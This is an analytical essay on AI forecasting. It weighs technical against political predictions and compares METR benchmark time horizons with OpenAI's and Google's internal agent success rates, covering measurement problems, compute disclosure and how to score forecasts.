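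Treating competitors separately would have slightly improved forecasts of AI revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observed that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about $20 billion in annualised revenue, and most of the other $10 billion was Anthropic's. Extending each company's trend separately gives about $74 billion for mid-July 2026, compared with $71 billion from extending the total. The actual figure was $100 billion, so using separate trends would have removed only about a tenth of the error. For the end of 2026, separate trends give about $170 billion, and extending the total gives about $146 billion.

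### Whether technical forecasts beat political ones

If people can predict technology better than politics, a model of AI progress gains less from a policy term than from a compute term. The usual evidence is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, written before ChatGPT existed. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) breaks its sections for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions. The grader spent about an hour on them, relying mostly on intuition and a few quick searches:

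| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as one would expect for a longer-range forecast. One of the most impressive correct predictions was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A reader pointed to xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as a close match. The grader thought the scenario underestimated capabilities overall.

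These counts don't separate technical predictions from political ones. The grader had the impression, from skimming the list, that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about society. Nardo supports this with examples of failed political and cultural predictions, including a surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and AI persuasion that shifted people's political views. Kokotajlo has since conceded that the forecasts about propaganda and persuasion were largely wrong. Nardo's assessment gives examples rather than a score, and it isn't independent of the earlier evaluation, which it cites as support.

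The difficulty of the individual predictions could also explain the pattern. The grader rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on), and every prediction that was clearly wrong had a rating of at least 3. If the political predictions had higher ratings on average, they would fail more often even if politics were no harder to predict than technology. Comparing technical and political predictions with the same rating would test this, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

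Some misses fall between the two categories. In the scenario, the chip shortage eased in 2024 because the industry had built many new factories. The grader found seven that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Three of them seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced chips. This was a forecast about compute supply, which multi-factor models treat as relatively predictable.

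Nardo's explanation is that technical forecasters could follow straight lines on log charts, while questions such as whether the US and China will negotiate have no such trend to extend. The natural baseline for those questions is a forecast of no change, which would have been more accurate than the scenario on most of Nardo's political examples. But it would have missed the American export order of June 2026, which came from an administration that had generally favoured deregulation.

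According to Nardo, AI Futures Project takes the political response as given rather than predicting it. Lifland and colleagues therefore make their 2027 dates conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. If superhuman AI researchers haven't arrived by 2028, graders will have to decide whether such a slowdown took place before they can score the forecast.

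## Whether benchmark trends match performance in real work

A trend line can correctly predict the next time horizon and still mislead people who think the horizon is the length of job AI can do at work. Kwa and colleagues wrote in the paper that introduced the measure that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". Yet according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who post the chart online often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

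### Projected horizons and company data

In November 2026, Naam compared projected time horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. Two of the projections start from a model's ECI score, which Naam converted to a METR-style horizon. The table shows how many times longer each projection was than the horizon in the company's data:

| Projection | OpenAI | Google |
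|---|---|---|
| ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI score of the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The top row is the fairest comparison, because the bottom one compares a company's results with the best model from any developer. Naam puts the best model's horizon at 26.7 hours, so the ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a summary of the model's abilities and limits.

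OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains how the company measures success. An AI classifier judges whether coding agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. A second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives newer results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) lists the success rates without human help, which are in the top two rows below. The horizons come from a logistic curve through those rates, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint:

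| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies, but it is uncertain because the curve has to extend far below two hours to reach 80%. The 50% horizon is much more certain. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks, about 40 hours, is 18 times as long as that 50% horizon.

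The gap is wider at 80% because success depends less on task length at OpenAI than on METR's tasks. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.46 at OpenAI, compared with 0.60 on METR's tasks if the 80% horizon there is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Agents at OpenAI therefore fail fairly often even on short tasks.

### What counts as a task and a success

Some of the gap comes from how each group measures human time. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would be faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume that one of its own researchers is doing the job, they will be shorter than METR's for the same work.

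METR's tasks also differ from real work in that they are self-contained and mostly well defined, and a program can grade the answers. A researcher's request may depend on months of earlier decisions that nobody wrote down. Kwa explains that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so such tasks tend to overstate performance at work.

Researchers can also step in when an agent gets stuck. OpenAI found that over half of the successful 4- to 8-hour tasks in the six months to July involved at least one intervention. Including these assisted successes would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length. An agent that needs one correction in a day's work may still save a researcher most of that day, so a 12-minute horizon is a poor measure of how useful the agent is.

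In September, OpenAI announced that it had met a goal set a year earlier, to build an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on 4- to 8-hour tasks, because the definition allows for human help.

The average also covers very different kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. On the October curve, making a task about 40 times longer has an equally large effect. The mix of work could therefore have an effect as large as the whole gap that Naam found.

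### Objections to the comparison

In an addendum, Naam addresses the objection that the ECI may be a poor basis for projecting horizons. METR measured GPT-6 Astra's horizon directly, which avoids converting from ECI scores. Recent 80% horizons have been between a twelfth and a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 8 hours, which is still 17 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

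Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. To make up a 33-fold gap, its agents would have to be five doublings ahead, or about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Public benchmark scores show no such lead, since GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the ECI in mid-September. Anthropic's internal figures are inconclusive. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But "led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. Nobody can convert that share into a time horizon, and METR had to leave out most of the more informative evidence it saw at Anthropic.

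The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Suppose 15% of the tasks were impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. An agent would then need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With METR's usual slope, the 80% horizon would be a fifth as long, while the 50% horizon would fall by only about a third. If 20% or more of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

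Faulty tasks can also make METR's time horizons unreliable at higher success rates. Kwa gives the example of a benchmark on which faulty tasks limit every model to 98%, so each model's 99% horizon would be zero. The 50% horizon is therefore a safer basis for comparing benchmarks with real work, although many employers need better than 50% reliability.

### Whether the gap is constant or widening

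If real-work horizons were always the same fraction of benchmark horizons, a trend line would still give the right growth rate. Anyone who wanted to predict real work would only have to add a delay:

delay = doubling time · log₂(gap)

A constant 33-fold gap would put performance in real work about 18 months behind the benchmark trend if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or nearly three years behind if it is 207 days. If the gap is widening, the delay keeps growing, and the trend also overstates how fast performance in real work is improving.

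Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. The next table checks this over a slightly longer period. It divides METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 (February) and GPT-6 Astra (September) by the fitted OpenAI horizons for March and October:

| Success rate | Gap in early 2026 | Gap in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
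| 50% | 14-fold | 18-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 12- to 29-fold |
| 80%, leaving out 15% of tasks as impossible | 3.5-fold | 6- to 14-fold |

The change at 50% is well within METR's measurement error, but at 80% the gap at least doubled. Impossible tasks explain some of the increase, since they make up a growing share of failures as agents improve. The gap still widens when those tasks are excluded.

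The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers were probably not using Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. The new tasks are more open-ended, which should have narrowed the later gap. The 80% horizons at OpenAI also depend on extending a curve drawn through only two points.

The work that people give to agents also changes. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's success rates may have risen partly because researchers got better at choosing what to delegate, in which case the agents improved less than the rates suggest. But people may also have delegated harder work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of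 2026. If requests of a given length also became harder, the success rates understate the agents' improvement.

A fixed set of real tasks would remove this problem, because every new model would be tested on the same work. But the set would gradually become less realistic as people stopped doing the tasks that AI could handle.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included tasks whose results a program can't easily check. Newsroom America describes two of them, both relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

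Scores on designing evaluations have still improved. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than the standard for a design METR would use. Nobody knows how far apart these grades are, so they show the direction of progress but not its speed, and a forecaster can't fit a meaningful line through them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

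Slower progress in real work would fit Epoch AI's finding that the speed-up in AI progress was clearest in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

In interviews, OpenAI staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents. These accounts suggest that the agents' judgement is improving, but they are too little evidence to say how fast.

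### When human time measures difficulty

A time horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models.

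To test the curve, they split the tasks into five groups, keeping similar tasks together, and predicted each group from the other four. The curve beat a straight-line version on all 12 scores, which combined several scoring rules with different ways of weighting the tasks. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The two versions gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

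The researchers also rescaled the models' estimated abilities and plotted them on the same chart as METR's horizons. The two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). METR's trend line may therefore be a better guide to growth in general software ability than to the exact length of task that AI can complete.

How gains in ability convert into longer time horizons matters most for long-range forecasts. METR's tasks go up to about 30 hours, so nobody has measured how much harder month-long tasks are than week-long ones. If they are barely harder, as they would be if an AI could split them into independent pieces, a small gain in ability could take the horizon from weeks to months. If difficulty rises faster with length, the horizon could stall even while ability keeps growing at the same rate.

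In other fields, the time a task takes a human is sometimes a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study that found human time only weakly related to AI success on video questions, and a study by Mertens and others that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. Kwa adds that OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's chance of success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. The price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved, and Kwa doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

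Even where the measure works, horizons vary widely between kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceived images poorly. A 33-fold gap between two kinds of work is therefore not unusual, and a forecast for one kind can't simply be applied to another.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

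The best models now succeed on most short tasks, so their time horizons depend mainly on a few long ones. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. If a model solves half of these long tasks, with METR's usual slope and one yes-or-no result per task, the 95% interval for its horizon extends by a factor of almost 4 in either direction with 14 tasks and about 2.3 with 31.

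Eight attempts at the same task add much less information than one attempt at each of eight different tasks, because repeated attempts usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

Saturation makes the estimate still more fragile. Take 31 tasks of similar length:

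| Tasks solved | Effect on the estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| from 15 to 17 | 1.35 times as long |
| from 28 to 30 | 3.9 times as long |

Two extra successes matter nearly three times as much near the top, so one or two faulty tasks can distort the result.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. For 29% of METR's tasks, including most of the long ones, the human completion times are expert estimates rather than measurements. The measured times are biased low because METR averages only successful attempts, which tend to be faster.

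An error in the time estimates for the long tasks alone would distort the measured growth rate. Suppose a model family's measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, a doubling every 4 months. If the experts' estimates for the long tasks are double the true times, the horizon actually rose to 8 hours, a doubling every 5.3 months. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this possibility about the apparent acceleration in 2025.

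Random errors in the human times matter much less. ErnestScribbler found that including them widened the intervals for individual models by only 14% and barely changed the doubling time.

### How few models have both compute and horizon data

These problems affect any forecast of the time horizon, but a forecast based on compute also needs to know how much compute each model used. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how often both figures were available for 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026:

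| Kind of system | Number | With estimated training compute | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Costa chose the systems for the audit, and other selections would give somewhat different numbers, but the pattern is clear. Researchers know the compute behind open models but lack METR horizons for them. For most closed models, they have the horizons but don't know the compute. None of the closed models released in 2026 had a compute estimate.

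A forecaster could fit a line through the seven systems with both figures, but couldn't separate the effect of training compute from the effects of better algorithms, more compute used when answering, or changes in testing. When a trend based on dates predicts such data better than one based on compute, poor disclosure of compute may be part of the reason.

Costa also compared the horizons of seven systems on METR's old and enlarged task suites. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Growth would therefore look about 20% faster on the new suite even if the models were the same. METR's recent doubling times did shorten by about that much when it changed suites. Seven systems are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31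 systems.

The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's programme supplied 52 of the 71 measurements and similar results in the audit. By a standard index of concentration, the audit has the equivalent of fewer than two equally large sources. A mistake in METR's tasks or methods would affect most of the evidence, and more measurements from METR wouldn't reveal it.

### Outcomes on which to score a trend forecast

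A trend forecast is easiest to score fairly when later models take the same tasks and still find some of them too hard. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 met this condition for METR's 2025 forecast. Claude Mythos did not, because its results were above 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable. When the tasks change, a grader should first convert old scores to the new scale, using enough models tested on both sets of tasks. Otherwise the forecast can look more or less accurate only because the tasks changed.

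Scoring forecasts on the growth rate is fairer than scoring them on the exact horizon. Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend one of the paper's most important results and warns against reading much into a 10% or 20% difference between two models. A forecast of the exact horizon should count as wrong only if it misses by more than the measurement error, which has been at least a factor of two for recent models.

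Whether company data can count against a forecast depends on what the forecaster claimed. METR's measured time horizons kept pace with a central run of the AI Futures Project's April 2025 model, and this comparison tests a prediction about benchmark tasks. Naam found the AI 2027 scenario's time horizon 111 times too long for work at OpenAI. That finding matters because the scenario also predicted that AI would take over real research, which requires more than success on benchmarks.

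Some forecasters already allow for a gap between benchmarks and real work by requiring a long benchmark horizon before they expect AI to replace programmers. Kokotajlo currently requires a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, for an Automated Coder. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, that would equal a horizon of about 60 hours on real work. A grader can check this allowance separately from the forecast of when the one-year horizon will arrive.

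Forecasters can also extrapolate results from real work directly. A straight line in logits through OpenAI's figures for March and October gives 68% unaided success on 2- to 4-hour tasks in April 2027, and 62% on 4- to 8-hour tasks. Two points are a weak basis for a forecast, and impossible tasks could hold both rates down. But if OpenAI keeps its definitions and publishes the mix of tasks, forecasters can test the trend against its next figures without converting from a benchmark.
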